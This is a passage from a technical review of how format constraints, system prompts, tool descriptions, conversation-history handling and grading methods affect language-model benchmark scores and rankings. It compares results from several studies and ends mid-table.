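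Tam and colleagues concluded that parsing errors were not the main cause of the losses. This is true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which lost 27 points on mathematics under the JSON instruction although only 0.1% of its replies failed to parse. It is also true of Llama on last letters. But Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4% on mathematics, and 60% of its replies failed to parse. Llama lost 26 points on mathematics, and 23% of its replies failed to parse. In these two cases, unreadable replies could account for nearly the whole loss. Haiku scored 87.0% when the prompt asked for JSON without specifying a schema.

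In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied on behalf of .txt, which develops software for constrained decoding. His best point is that the prompts were unequal. In the saved data for JSON mode on the last-letter task, the prompt told Llama to "use the tool" but did not name a tool, mention JSON or give a schema. Llama's score of 7.6% is therefore very weak evidence about the effect of JSON.

Kurt's complaint about parsing is correct but doesn't support his argument. Tam and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku to extract answers and called it a "perfect" parser. On one set of saved free-text replies, it gave a score of 57%, while search patterns Kurt wrote by hand gave 61%. A better parser would have raised the free-text score and made JSON look worse by comparison.

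Kurt also reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Constrained output scored 78% on mathematics, 77% on last letters and 44% on swaps, against 77%, 73% and 41% without the constraint. He concludes that constrained decoding improves performance, but these results are not strong enough to show that. The last-letter test has 150 questions, so the four-point lead is only six questions. The unconstrained 73% also came from a prompt that asked for JSON, so the comparison doesn't measure how asking for JSON affects the score. The reruns do show that JSON output doesn't always cause a large drop in scores.

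Castillo (2024), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, traced the problem with Gemini 1.5 Flash to the order of the fields. Google's software library sorted them alphabetically, which put "answer" before "reasoning". Castillo renamed "answer" to "solution", which comes after "reasoning", and improved the prompts. With an enforced schema, Gemini then scored 93% on mathematics and 81% on last letters, both within two points of its free-text scores.

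Fixing the order did not remove every loss. On the swaps task, Gemini scored 97% in free text, 92% when the prompt asked for the schema, and 86% when the API enforced it. With three worked examples in the prompt, the corresponding scores were 93%, 98% and 85%. Asking for the schema lowered the score without examples and raised it with them, but enforcing the schema lowered it in both cases.

### Separating the instruction from the decoder

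In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) made this comparison on a larger scale. They gave six open-weight models problems in mathematics, science and logic, asked for four formats, and ran the same prompts with and without constrained decoding. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt alone requested a format, and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it. Enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 56% to 92% without improving accuracy.

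The format instruction seems to affect answers partly by changing how much the model writes. Formatted replies were shorter than free-form ones in 71% of about 110,000 pairs. Answers went from right to wrong most often where the length had changed most, in either direction. Length may not be the cause, since hard problems probably also produce the longest replies.

Enforcing a format lowers scores only slightly on average, but in some cases the drop is very large. GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics when the API enforced XML, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". When the prompt asked for XML without enforcement, the model lost about three points. Its predecessor, GPT-5 nano, did not have this problem with the same prompt, and Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the newer model for enforced JSON only.

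GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did no worse on average when they were told to use the format but not forced to. Training therefore seems able to remove this loss, though nobody outside the companies knows what kind of training did it.

### The spare-capacity explanation

Fan (2026) argues instead, in *Capacity, Not Format*, that a required format weakens reasoning only when the task already strains the model's capacity, but that the effect is then large. On this view, the newer closed models seemed unaffected only because the tests were too easy for them.

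Fan's main test uses 100 of the hardest problems in MATH. A long JSON prompt requires both a format and particular content, such as the known values, the approach and a check on each step. Fan's "detailed prose" prompt, a control that earlier studies lacked, requires the same content in ordinary text. The scores are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Model | Think step by step | Detailed prose | JSON |
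|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | – | 44.0 |

Sonnet stayed near 89% throughout, and also in XML. For Haiku, the extra content appears to cost 8 points and the format another 28.

However, Haiku's 28-point gap comes mostly from a limit on reply length. Fan allowed 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON replies hit that limit. With 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored 84.0% in JSON, above its score for detailed prose. Fan reports this and counts running out of tokens as one way of running out of capacity. That stretches the idea a long way, since an evaluator can fix the problem by raising the token limit. GPT-4o mini is much better evidence because none of its JSON replies hit the limit, a higher limit barely helped, and JSON scored 19 points below detailed prose.

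Fan then varied the size of the schema. A light schema, with a single field for reasoning, lowered none of the four models' scores by more than a point. The full schema, whose prompt is 1,774 characters long, lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 23 points. This also explains why Lee and colleagues found no loss for Haiku, since their schema had only a reasoning field and an answer field. A schema with only an answer field cut GPT-4o's score from 56% to 17% because it left no room to reason.

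The evidence that format doesn't affect Sonnet is weaker than the table suggests. In a later rerun with the full schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, compared with 93% in the original batch of the schema test. Its other scores stayed about the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change on the provider's servers, but it occurred only with the most demanding format, so it is hard to distinguish from a format effect.

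The theory in its simple form does not predict Opus 4.7's loss in JSON, if that loss is real. On 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the model scored 96.2% with free reasoning and 91.0% in JSON. Fan presents this as evidence that formats hurt even frontier models when they are near their limits. But a model that solves 96% of the problems ought to have plenty of capacity to spare, and Fan's own practical rule is that formats are safe above 90%.

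The drop may be due to chance. Opus missed ten problems only with JSON and three only without it, and if JSON had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time. Opus also scored 4 points lower with JSON on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, which could be chance too. Pooling the two tests gives p = 0.024, but Fan chose to pool them after seeing the results. Adding a third benchmark, on which JSON made almost no difference, raises p to 0.17.

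The theory could still hold if spare capacity varies by problem. Opus might have plenty on most of AIME and very little on the ten problems it lost. Researchers could test this by running Opus on each problem many times in free text, then checking whether JSON lowers accuracy most on the problems it solves only some of the time. Until then, GPT-4o mini's results support the theory, and the AIME result adds little to it.

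### Reasoning first, formatting second

If reasoning and formatting interfere, doing one after the other should help. When Fan asked models to reason freely and then write the JSON, GPT-4o mini's score rose from 37% to 57%, close to the 60% it reached with no required format. Lee and colleagues used a second call to convert a free-text answer into the required format, which significantly improved scores for 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened two. Turning on the models' built-in thinking improved 43 combinations but worsened 11.

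Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, do both steps in a single reply. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger, such as an opening brace, and the decoder then enforces the format. The method adds only 10 to 20 tokens. On the tasks from Tam and colleagues' study, it beat two-step conversion in nearly every comparison, but some of the gain came from better answer extraction. Llama 3 8B's diagnosis score rose from 12% to 30%, but Nguyen and colleagues note that the old parser had often missed the answer on that task. A brace is also a risky trigger because a model that uses one while reasoning would start the constrained part too early.

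*Think-Augmented Function Calling* (2026) adds a "think" parameter to each function so that the model reasons inside the tool call. It reports more accurate arguments on ToolBench, a tool-use benchmark, especially for functions with many parameters. Field order matters here too, because the extra parameter can only help if the model fills it in before the others.

In *Brief Is Better*, Qi (2026) tested how much free reasoning a function call needs. Three small models attempted 200 BFCL tasks, each with two to four candidate functions. Qi cut off the reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and then asked for the JSON call. The table gives accuracy in percent.

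| Reasoning tokens | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Phi-3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0 | 40.5 | 29.5 |
| 32 | 64.0 | 82.5 | 86.0 |
| 128 | 51.5 | 36.0 | 74.5 |
| 256 | 25.0 | 18.0 | 66.5 |
| 512 | 22.5 | 14.0 | 57.5 |

A sentence or so of reasoning helped a lot. It cut the share of tasks in which the smallest model chose the wrong candidate function from 30.5% to 1.5%. With 256 tokens of reasoning, that share rose back to 28%, and the model invented a function in another 18% of tasks.

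Qi reads the decline as a failure of long reasoning, but the models may instead have finished reasoning and kept writing. Both Qwen models used every available token, whatever the limit. After 256 tokens on a question about weather, one of them called an invented photosynthesis function, which suggests that it had started on a different question. Phi-3 mini often stopped by itself, and its score declined much less. The result is good evidence that a little reasoning before a call helps, but it does not show that a model trained to reason at length would do worse.

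Qi also tried forcing the function name to be one of the candidates. With no reasoning, this raised the 7B model's score from 40.5% to 58.5%. After 32 tokens of reasoning, it lowered the score from 82.5% to 63.5%, and every failure was in the arguments. Qi explains the drop by saying that the model handles a name it has been given differently from one it has just written. But a model of this kind computes the same thing from the same tokens whether it wrote them or was given them, so a more likely cause is that the inserted text differed from what the model would have written, or was split into tokens differently.

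### From mathematics to tool calls

In the mathematics tests, the model often has to fit a long derivation inside the format, which most tool calls don't require. In the lamp exchange, the model had to choose carefully among twelve lamps, but the call only had to copy four values. If the harness lets the model think before it calls, little of its reasoning has to fit the format. The large losses on mathematics are therefore a poor guide to how much an ordinary agent loses, and Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to function calling.

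Those losses are relevant when a harness forces the model to call a tool immediately. Fan had GPT-4o mini submit its MATH answers through a function. When the API forced the call, the model wrote no reasoning first and scored 10%, compared with 60% in free text. When the call was optional, the model mostly didn't use the function and scored 57%. Claude Haiku 4.5, whose API allows text before a call, scored 88%. An agent benchmark that forces a call on every turn could lower scores in the same way, at least for models with no separate reasoning phase.

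Enforcing a call's format mostly just fixes malformed calls when models reason freely first or the task is simple. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured this on BFCL. Llama and Mistral models already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcing a schema did not change their accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, the schema raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 points and accuracy by 5.5 points, so about a third of the added valid calls were also correct.

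The decision whether to call a tool at all is more vulnerable. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026; not the first author of *The Format Tax*) tested Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters in English and Korean. Each model had to pick one of ten tools or answer "None", and the grammar allowed all eleven answers. Compared with free generation, the constraint improved tool choice for every model in both languages. But the smallest model's rate of correctly answering "None" in English fell from 65% to 35.5%, much as in the invented weather example.

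A constraint also determines where the reply ends, and Lee measured that effect separately. For the smallest model, tested in Korean, stopping the reply after one line lowered correct refusals by 20 points, and adding the grammar then raised them by 19.5. A study that compared only free and constrained output would have found almost no effect. Most of the recovered refusals had been unreadable without the grammar, so it mainly repaired the output and did not improve the model's judgment.

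These function-calling tests all use single calls, and mostly small models. They don't show what happens over a long task, where one extra call can affect every later step. A strict parser may also reject a reply that puts reasoning before the call, as Kutschka and Geiger found. The model in *From Language to Action in Arabic* (2026) was trained to reason before every call. It named the right function in 99% of 240 test cases, but strict format checkers counted many of its replies as parse failures.

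## Changes to the system prompt and the conversation history

A model on a long tool-use task processes far more text than it generates. When Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4o on τ-bench's retail tasks, input made up 96% of the agent's cost, mainly because the system prompt contained a long policy and all the function definitions. Whoever built the benchmark or the harness chose nearly all of the input, apart from the customer's messages.

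*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) varied several parts of the input on BFCL's multi-turn tasks without changing the models' weights. It tested small open-weight Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

| What changed | Effect on the multi-turn score |
|---|---|
| Random seed only | Up to about 3 points either way |
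| History in the model's own chat template, not pasted into one user turn | 6 to 8 points higher |
| Reasoning from earlier turns kept, not dropped | 2 to 5 points higher |
| A stronger system prompt (Qwen3-4B) | 14.5 points higher |

The seed determines the random choices a model makes when it samples tokens. It hardly affected single-turn scores, but in a longer task one different early call can change the rest of the conversation. Liu and colleagues therefore averaged most of their results over three seeds. Many papers on tool calling still report one run, and a gap of two or three points between single runs means little.

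The researchers kept the better setting after each test, so Qwen3-4B was already using the native template and the earlier reasoning when it scored 22.7% with BFCL's default prompt. If the effects are additive, which nobody tested, the same model would score roughly 10 to 14% with the worst combination of settings and 37% with the best.

### General instructions

Liu and colleagues made what they describe as a small edit to BFCL's default prompt, which raised Qwen3-4B's score from 22.7% to 37.2%. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and reached 39.4%. Comparing the trained model with the untrained one under the default prompt would show a gain of 16.7 points, but the prompt edit alone accounts for 14.5 of those points. The remaining 2.2 points are hard to distinguish from noise, since the two averages have spreads of 1.4 and 0.7 points.

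The training did improve the model's score on ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark. With the default prompt, the trained model scored 77.5% and the untrained one 65.4%. An earlier version, trained on less data, scored only 66.0%.

The edit also moves Qwen3-4B from 11 points below Grok 4's official BFCL multi-turn score to 3 points above it. This is not evidence that Qwen3-4B is the better model, because Grok 4 ran without the stronger prompt.

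The default prompt includes the line "You should only return the function calls in your response" and asks the model to keep writing calls until it has fulfilled the request. The stronger one adds four numbered notes:

1. Once a call completes the request, "return a concise plain-text summary and stop". Ask the user if a required parameter is missing.
2. Check each tool's description, required fields and parameter types.
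3. Break complex requests into steps, and "never use fictitious parameters or placeholders".
4. After an error, work out what went wrong and try again.

Liu and colleagues checked whether length alone could explain the gain, with one run per prompt.

| Prompt for Qwen3-4B | Average input tokens | Multi-turn score |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 228 | 22.9% |
| Default, printed twice | 452 | 23.6% |
| Stronger, notes 1 and 2 only | 302 | 36.0% |
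| Stronger, all four notes | 448 | 37.5% |

Prompt length clearly didn't cause Qwen's gain, and notes 3 and 4 add almost nothing. It is less clear whether notes 1 and 2 caused it, because the two prompts also specify different call layouts. The default uses Python-style calls in square brackets, while the stronger prompt uses JSON between a pair of tags, as in Qwen's own chat template. The version with only two notes presumably used the JSON layout too, and no run combined that layout with the old instructions. Claude Sonnet 4's losses on MCPVerse show that an unfamiliar layout can lower scores substantially, so the layout could account for a good part of Qwen's gain.

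The instruction to stop is another possible explanation. A model that followed the default prompt exactly would write only calls, so it would have no obvious way to end a turn. Any extra call that changes the database can then make the model fail a task it had already solved.

GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that does not reason before it answers, also had a problem with stopping, but it tended to stop too early. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* recommends three short reminders for any agent prompt. The first is to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved". The second is to look things up with tools instead of guessing. The third, which is optional, is to plan before each call and reflect afterwards. According to OpenAI, the three together raised the model's score on an internal version of SWE-bench Verified by "close to 20%". In a separate comparison, explicit planning added 4%, so most of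 the gain probably came from the other two.

This is weaker evidence than Liu and colleagues provide. OpenAI doesn't report the number of runs or make clear whether the 20% is relative or in percentage points. If the reminders were the last change before the model reached its published 55%, the score without them was about 46% if the 20% is relative, or about 35% if it is in percentage points.

The full prompt behind OpenAI's best score is much longer than the reminders. It instructs the model to make any tool call it announces and states that hidden tests must pass. The mention of hidden tests is a hint about the grader that a programmer with a broken library would have no reason to include.

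Instructions about other matters can change how a model uses tools. A line about the form of the final answer can stop it from calling them at all, and a remark about procedure can change what it does with a result. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) put 542 factual questions to open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered from memory, then answered again after seeing a tool result that the researchers had made either right or wrong. The prompt included a statement that the tool could not be called again. Without that statement, Llama 3.1 8B followed a correct result 9.3 percentage points less often when its memory was wrong (95% interval 4.8 to 13.8). When its memory was right and the tool was wrong, it kept its own answer 1.9 points less often, a difference well within chance.

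Varlamov and colleagues conclude that the sentence makes the model follow a correct tool but does not help it resist an incorrect one. The results would also fit if removing the sentence spoiled a tenth of all replies, perhaps because the model tried to call the tool again and gave no answer. With the standard prompts, Llama followed correct results about 93% of the time and kept its own correct answer against a wrong tool about 17% of the time. Losing a tenth of replies would lower these rates by about 9 and 2 points, which matches the observed drops. Accuracy also fell by 5.6 points on questions where memory and tool agreed, and choosing the wrong source can't explain that loss.

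Instructions that do address the tool's reliability have larger effects, some of them undesirable. Asking Llama to judge which source was more likely to be correct raised the rate at which it kept a correct answer by 32 percentage points. It also made the model follow correct tools 9 points less often and decline to answer after a tool error 54 points less often. An instruction to abstain and flag any disagreement reduced the rate of following correct tools from 88% to 24%. Measuring only resistance to bad tool results would have made the source-judging prompt look like an improvement.

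Across three ordinary wordings of the instructions, the rate at which a given model kept correct answers varied by 7 to 15 points, and Qwen2.5-7B ranked first under one wording and last under another.

### Task policy and the "think" tool

General advice mostly repeats what a capable model could have worked out, but a policy contains facts an agent cannot guess, such as an airline's baggage rules. Yao and colleagues measured the policy's effect in 2024 by deleting it from τ-bench's system prompt. The table gives success rates in percent.

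| Model | Retail, with policy | Retail, without | Airline, with policy | Airline, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2 | 56.8 | 33.2 | 10.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0 | 14.5 | 10.8 | 9.6 |

The shop's rules are close to common sense, and GPT-4o's score fell only slightly when they were removed from the prompt. On airline tasks, where allowances depend on cabin and membership tier, its score fell by two-thirds, to the same level as GPT-3.5 Turbo's score with the policy. Yao and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not process the airline rules. Nearly all of the gap between the two models on airline tasks therefore depends on whether the policy is in the prompt, so the airline score largely measures how well a model uses a long set of instructions.

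The airline policy was still difficult for models a year later. In March 2025, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench with a "think" tool, which adds the model's thoughts to a log. According to the definition reproduced in *The "think" tool* (Willison, 2025), the tool "will not obtain new information or change the database", so it only gives the model a place to reason between calls. For the airline, Anthropic also tried the tool with an optimized prompt, which asked the model to list the rules that applied to a request and gave examples of how to reason about them. The table gives the percent chance of success on one trial and on five in a row.

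| Configuration, airline tasks | One trial | All of five trials |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.2 | 10.0 |
| Extended thinking (reasoning before the reply) | 41.2 | 16.0 |
| "Think" tool | 40.4 | 10.0 |
| "Think" tool and optimized prompt | 58.4 | 34.0 |

(The text of the post gives 37.0% for the baseline and 57.0% for the best configuration, so the total gain is either 20 or 25 points.)

The tool alone added seven points on single trials, and the prompt added another 18. Anthropic reports that the improvements held up to five trials, but this is true only with the prompt, since the five-trial figure stayed at 10% with the tool alone. In the shop, Anthropic got its best result without a special prompt, when the tool raised the success rate from 78.3% to 81.2%.

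These results conflict less than they seem to with the original τ-bench paper, which found that a think function did not help. Yao and colleagues gave no figures for that test. They guessed that the reason was that the models had not been trained in such reasoning, and they may well be right. But the tool also did little for Claude 3.7 Sonnet until a prompt explained how to use it. The airline domain has only 50 tasks, so seven points is three or four tasks.

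Anthropic did not test the optimized prompt without the "think" tool. The prompt's examples of which airline rules to check could also help a model that reasons in ordinary text or uses extended thinking. Only the "think" tool came with these examples, so the comparison with extended thinking is uneven. Since December 2025, Anthropic has recommended extended thinking over the tool in most cases, saying that the feature has improved.

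Worked examples in a prompt can also leak test content to the agent. In December 2025 the maintainers of *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton University, removed all results from one agent because its demonstration file contained tasks from the test set.

### Tool descriptions

Instructions can also go in tool descriptions, though these are apparently not the best place for long ones. Anthropic found that complex guidance about the "think" tool worked better in the system prompt than in the tool's description. OpenAI similarly recommends for GPT-4.1 that tool usage examples go in the system prompt and that each tool's description be thorough but fairly short.

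A description can affect both which call the model makes and what it reads afterward. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave agents a geochemistry simulator and 158 multiple-choice questions. The simulator's report arrived either inside the tool result or as a file with a table of contents. GPT-5.2 scored about eight points lower with the file. It often didn't open the report and answered from a second output file it had defined itself, which showed the same number with more digits. It then tended to cut off the extra digits instead of rounding, and chose the wrong option.

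The tool's description also changed with the delivery method. One version discouraged further reading and the other required it, and Zhang and colleagues caution that the descriptions may have caused part of the difference in reading behavior. To hold the wording fixed, they took saved GPT-5.2 runs, stopped them after the first successful simulation, and continued each one with both delivery methods under the same system prompt. Delivery by file still lowered scores by 9.4 points (95% interval 4.6 to 14.5). The descriptions can't explain that drop, though they may still explain some of the difference in how often the agents opened the report.

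Zhang and colleagues then deliberately changed the wording by adding one of two versions of a note to the tool's description and to every result. The figures are percentages.

| Added note | GPT-5.2: report unopened | GPT-5.2: accuracy | GPT-5.1: report unopened | GPT-5.1: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 63.3 | 48.7 | 53.8 |
| How to round | 55.1 | 59.5 | 45.9 | 56.6 |
| Which file to trust | 0.0 | 66.8 | 1.6 | 61.7 |

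The rounding note addressed the visible mistake, but the agents kept truncating. The note about the file worked because it directed them to a number that needed no rounding. It also raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 73.4% to 81.6%, even though that model had shown no net loss when the file was introduced. Its success rate alone would have given no reason to suspect a problem with how it read the file.

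Part of the note would be useless outside the test. It explains that the report has the same precision as the answer options and that values in the other files can match a neighboring option, which more or less describes the trap in the questions. A developer could tell real users' agents which file is authoritative, but not how the test designers wrote the wrong answers.

Describing tools that a task doesn't need can also lower accuracy. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) added about three related tools to each of 200 BFCL questions. All nine models became less accurate, with losses ranging from 1 percentage point for Qwen2.5-72B to 7.5 for the 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.1. One point is only two questions, so the smaller losses could be chance. For instance, when asked for Manchester United's ranking, one agent used an added tool that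 fetched the whole league table.

### How earlier turns return to the prompt

Language models keep no memory between calls, so the harness has to send the conversation so far every time. In the native arrangement, the harness stores each message with its role and the chat template determines the layout. In what Liu and colleagues call the "context" arrangement, the harness pastes the whole conversation into a single user message under a heading. In the lamp exchange, the agent would then have received its own failed email lookup as part of a message from the customer.

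All three Qwen models tested scored 6 to 8 points higher with the native arrangement, although both arrangements contain the same information. This is probably because their training data included many conversations in their own template and few pasted logs. Some earlier research on training models to use tools pasted the history this way, so its scores are not comparable with those from the native arrangement.

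This also complicates the comparison between text templates and native function calling, because switching between them usually changes how the harness stores the conversation history too. LangChain's old scratchpad, for example, was much like the pasted history here. When a text template does worse on a multi-turn task, some of the loss may come from how the history is stored rather than from the Thought and Action labels.

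Reasoning is the largest part of the history, so a harness can save a lot of space by dropping it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this lowered the two Qwen3 models' scores by about 3 to 5 points. Larger models are affected too. According to The Decoder's *Prompting GPT-5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5's score on τ-bench's retail tasks rose from 73.9% to 78.2% when the harness switched to a newer API and passed earlier reasoning back to the model. OpenAI has since trained GPT-5.6 with reasoning that persists across turns. Discarding that reasoning would give GPT-5.6 a kind of input that was rare in its training and might lower its score by more, but the GPT-5 result isn't enough to tell.

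A harness also determines how a tool's result appears in the conversation history. In MemToC, Varlamov and colleagues presented the same value either as a tool's output or as a retrieved passage of text. When it was presented as a passage, Qwen2.5-7B followed it 35 points less often if it was wrong and 25 points less often if it was right. Llama 3.1 8B followed it 11 or 12 points less often in either case, and the other three models showed no clear change.

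Error messages had an even more uneven effect. Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 89% of the time after a message that the service was unavailable, but only 43% of the time after a timeout or a permission error. Llama declined 88% of the time after either an unavailable-service message or a timeout, and 51% of the time after a permission error. A benchmark that simulates every tool failure with the same message would rank these two models by how they respond to that message.

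### Rewording the user's request

Evaluators choose everything discussed so far, but they can't choose how real users phrase requests, so tests that reword requests measure a different kind of sensitivity. Some of the apparent sensitivity to users' wording comes from the grader. When Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor paraphrased their 200 BFCL requests, accuracy fell by 7 to 18 points, but 70 to 90% of the errors were mismatched parameter values, many of them acceptable. For example, the grader accepted "Miami, Florida" as a location but rejected "Miami, FL". In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) found losses that string matching is much less likely to explain, because they used WorkBench, a simulated office that grades the final state. GPT-5.6 Terra completed 90.7% of the email tasks when the requests had their original wording. Formal wording lowered this by 12.2 points and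 indirect wording, such as a hint or a stated need, by 10.7. An indirect request may leave doubt about whether the user wants anything done, although two of the researchers checked 120 reworded requests and agreed completely on whether each kept its intent. The two kinds of wording caused different failures. With formal wording, the share of tasks in which the model called no tool rose from 0.4% to 12.2%. With indirect wording it rose only to 1.5%, and most failures came from calls that left the mailbox in the wrong state.

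## How prompt wording changes which model ranks higher

Prompt wording changes a ranking only when it helps or hurts some models more than others. Researchers reported in 2023 that this happens often, but they tested models without tools, and part of the effect came from how they graded the answers. When models have tools, wording can also affect their ranking by changing whether a model calls a tool at all.

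### Early evidence from question answering

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts (colons, spaces, line breaks, capital letters and option numbering) across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With just ten random layouts per task, the median gap between a model's scores on its best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points. For LLaMA-2-13B, the gap reached 76 points.

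On a task that required sorting passages into four categories of stereotype, LLaMA-2-7B scored 4% when the prompt's labels "passage" and "answer" ended in a colon and 83% when they did not. The 4% score is well below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the colon likely made one wrong category the most probable answer to nearly every question.

Prompt layout also changed which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points in one layout, their order reversed by at least two points in another layout about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both differences were statistically significant.

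*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) reworded task instructions across 20 models and 39 tasks. It measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every wording ranks the models identically and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks. Small edits could have opposite effects on related models. For example, changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

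In Mizrahi and colleagues' most striking example, the model T0pp ranked first on a reasoning task under one paraphrase of the prompt and ninth under another. But they chose that pair of paraphrases because its two rankings disagreed most. A task with 175 paraphrases has about 15,000 pairs, so the most extreme pair is a poor guide to what an evaluator would usually see.

The ranking also depended on the method of combining scores across wordings. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first at 74% when each was scored on its best paraphrase of the prompt, but they averaged 17% and 15% over all paraphrases.

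He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, presented the same prompt content in plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-4 scored 76% with plain text and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 40%. With JSON, GPT-4 scored 22% and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 60%, so the older model led by 38 points. The JSON prompt may have changed the form of GPT-4's replies in a way the grader could not handle, since a change of format is very unlikely to have removed most of the model's programming ability.

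### How much came from the grading

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that grading methods explain much of the reported sensitivity. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities of the permitted answers, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact string match on most of their tasks. Both methods can miss a correct answer given in an unexpected form. For instance, one of Hua and colleagues' templates includes the instruction to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction gives a bare "B" a low probability as its next word, even when it would choose option B.

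Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 templates per benchmark. They graded the replies with the usual automatic methods and again with another language model, which judged whether each reply matched the reference answer. The table gives the average rank correlation between the model rankings from different templates, where 1 means identical rankings. Each row compares the two grading methods on the same models.

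| Benchmark | Models | Usual grading | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The judge made the rankings much more stable on four of the five benchmarks. The fifth, MATH, was already stable because its automatic grader recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions, so a well-written grading program can work as well as a judge. The judge also cut the standard deviation across templates from 14 points to 2 for Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, so newer models do not explain the improvement.

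Some sensitivity to the template remains, and the correlation on GPQA Diamond is still only 0.50. It rises to 0.90 when three closed models are included, probably because they score well above the open ones under any template. Human graders also found that at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the model's answer was right for 27% of questions, and for 48% of GPQA Diamond questions. Averages stayed stable because most of these changes cancelled out, which is more reassuring for ranking models than for relying on any single answer.

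Later work supports Hua and colleagues on paraphrases but not on typos and similar errors. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that paraphrasing multiple-choice questions lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models by about a point or less on average. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, dropped nearly six points. Typos, split words and similar errors lowered every model's score by between 6 and 10 points.

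Romanou and colleagues also report that a single change to the prompts altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Even one swap between two nearly equal models counts as an altered ranking, so this figure makes the changes seem larger than they were. Splitting words, for example, left a rank correlation of about 0.9, while putting quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt lowered it to about 0.65.

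In *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, changing the prompt moved a typical model's score by about 14% of the gap between the best and worst of 15 models. Models in the middle of the ranking changed places, often over a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale, but the strong models still scored above the weak ones.

The wording of the judge's prompt also matters. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judge models pairs of equivalent instructions. From the disagreement between each pair's verdicts, they subtracted the disagreement that appeared when a judge saw the same instruction twice. Rewording still changed verdicts on all four tasks, most of all when the judge had to rate coherence from 1 to 5.

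*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of how rewording a judge's prompt affects its ratings. Its judges rated answers against a reference on a five-point scale. Each judge's agreement with itself across five wordings, corrected for chance, averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0.20 for a Qwen3 model to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B, compared with 0.89 when an identical prompt was repeated. Rewording the prompt sometimes reversed the ranking of the models being evaluated. A judge can therefore remove one source of sensitivity and introduce another. Hua and colleagues gave their judge an easier job, a yes-or-no comparison with a known answer, but they did not test rewordings of its prompt.

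### Separating the tool from the decision to call it

Better grading cannot fix an answer that is wrong because the model didn't call its tool. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski give an example in which Qwen3-8B must count the non-hydrogen atoms in a small molecule, written as a string of symbols. The model has a tool that counts them, and under four of five prompt wordings it calls the tool and answers correctly. Under the other wording, which shows the molecule before the question, it counts the atoms in prose, runs out of tokens without calling the tool, and answers incorrectly. When the prompt already includes the tool's result, the model answers correctly under all five wordings.

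The study uses six open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each answers questions in five domains, with five wordings per domain.

| Domain | Questions | What the tools return |
|---|---|---|
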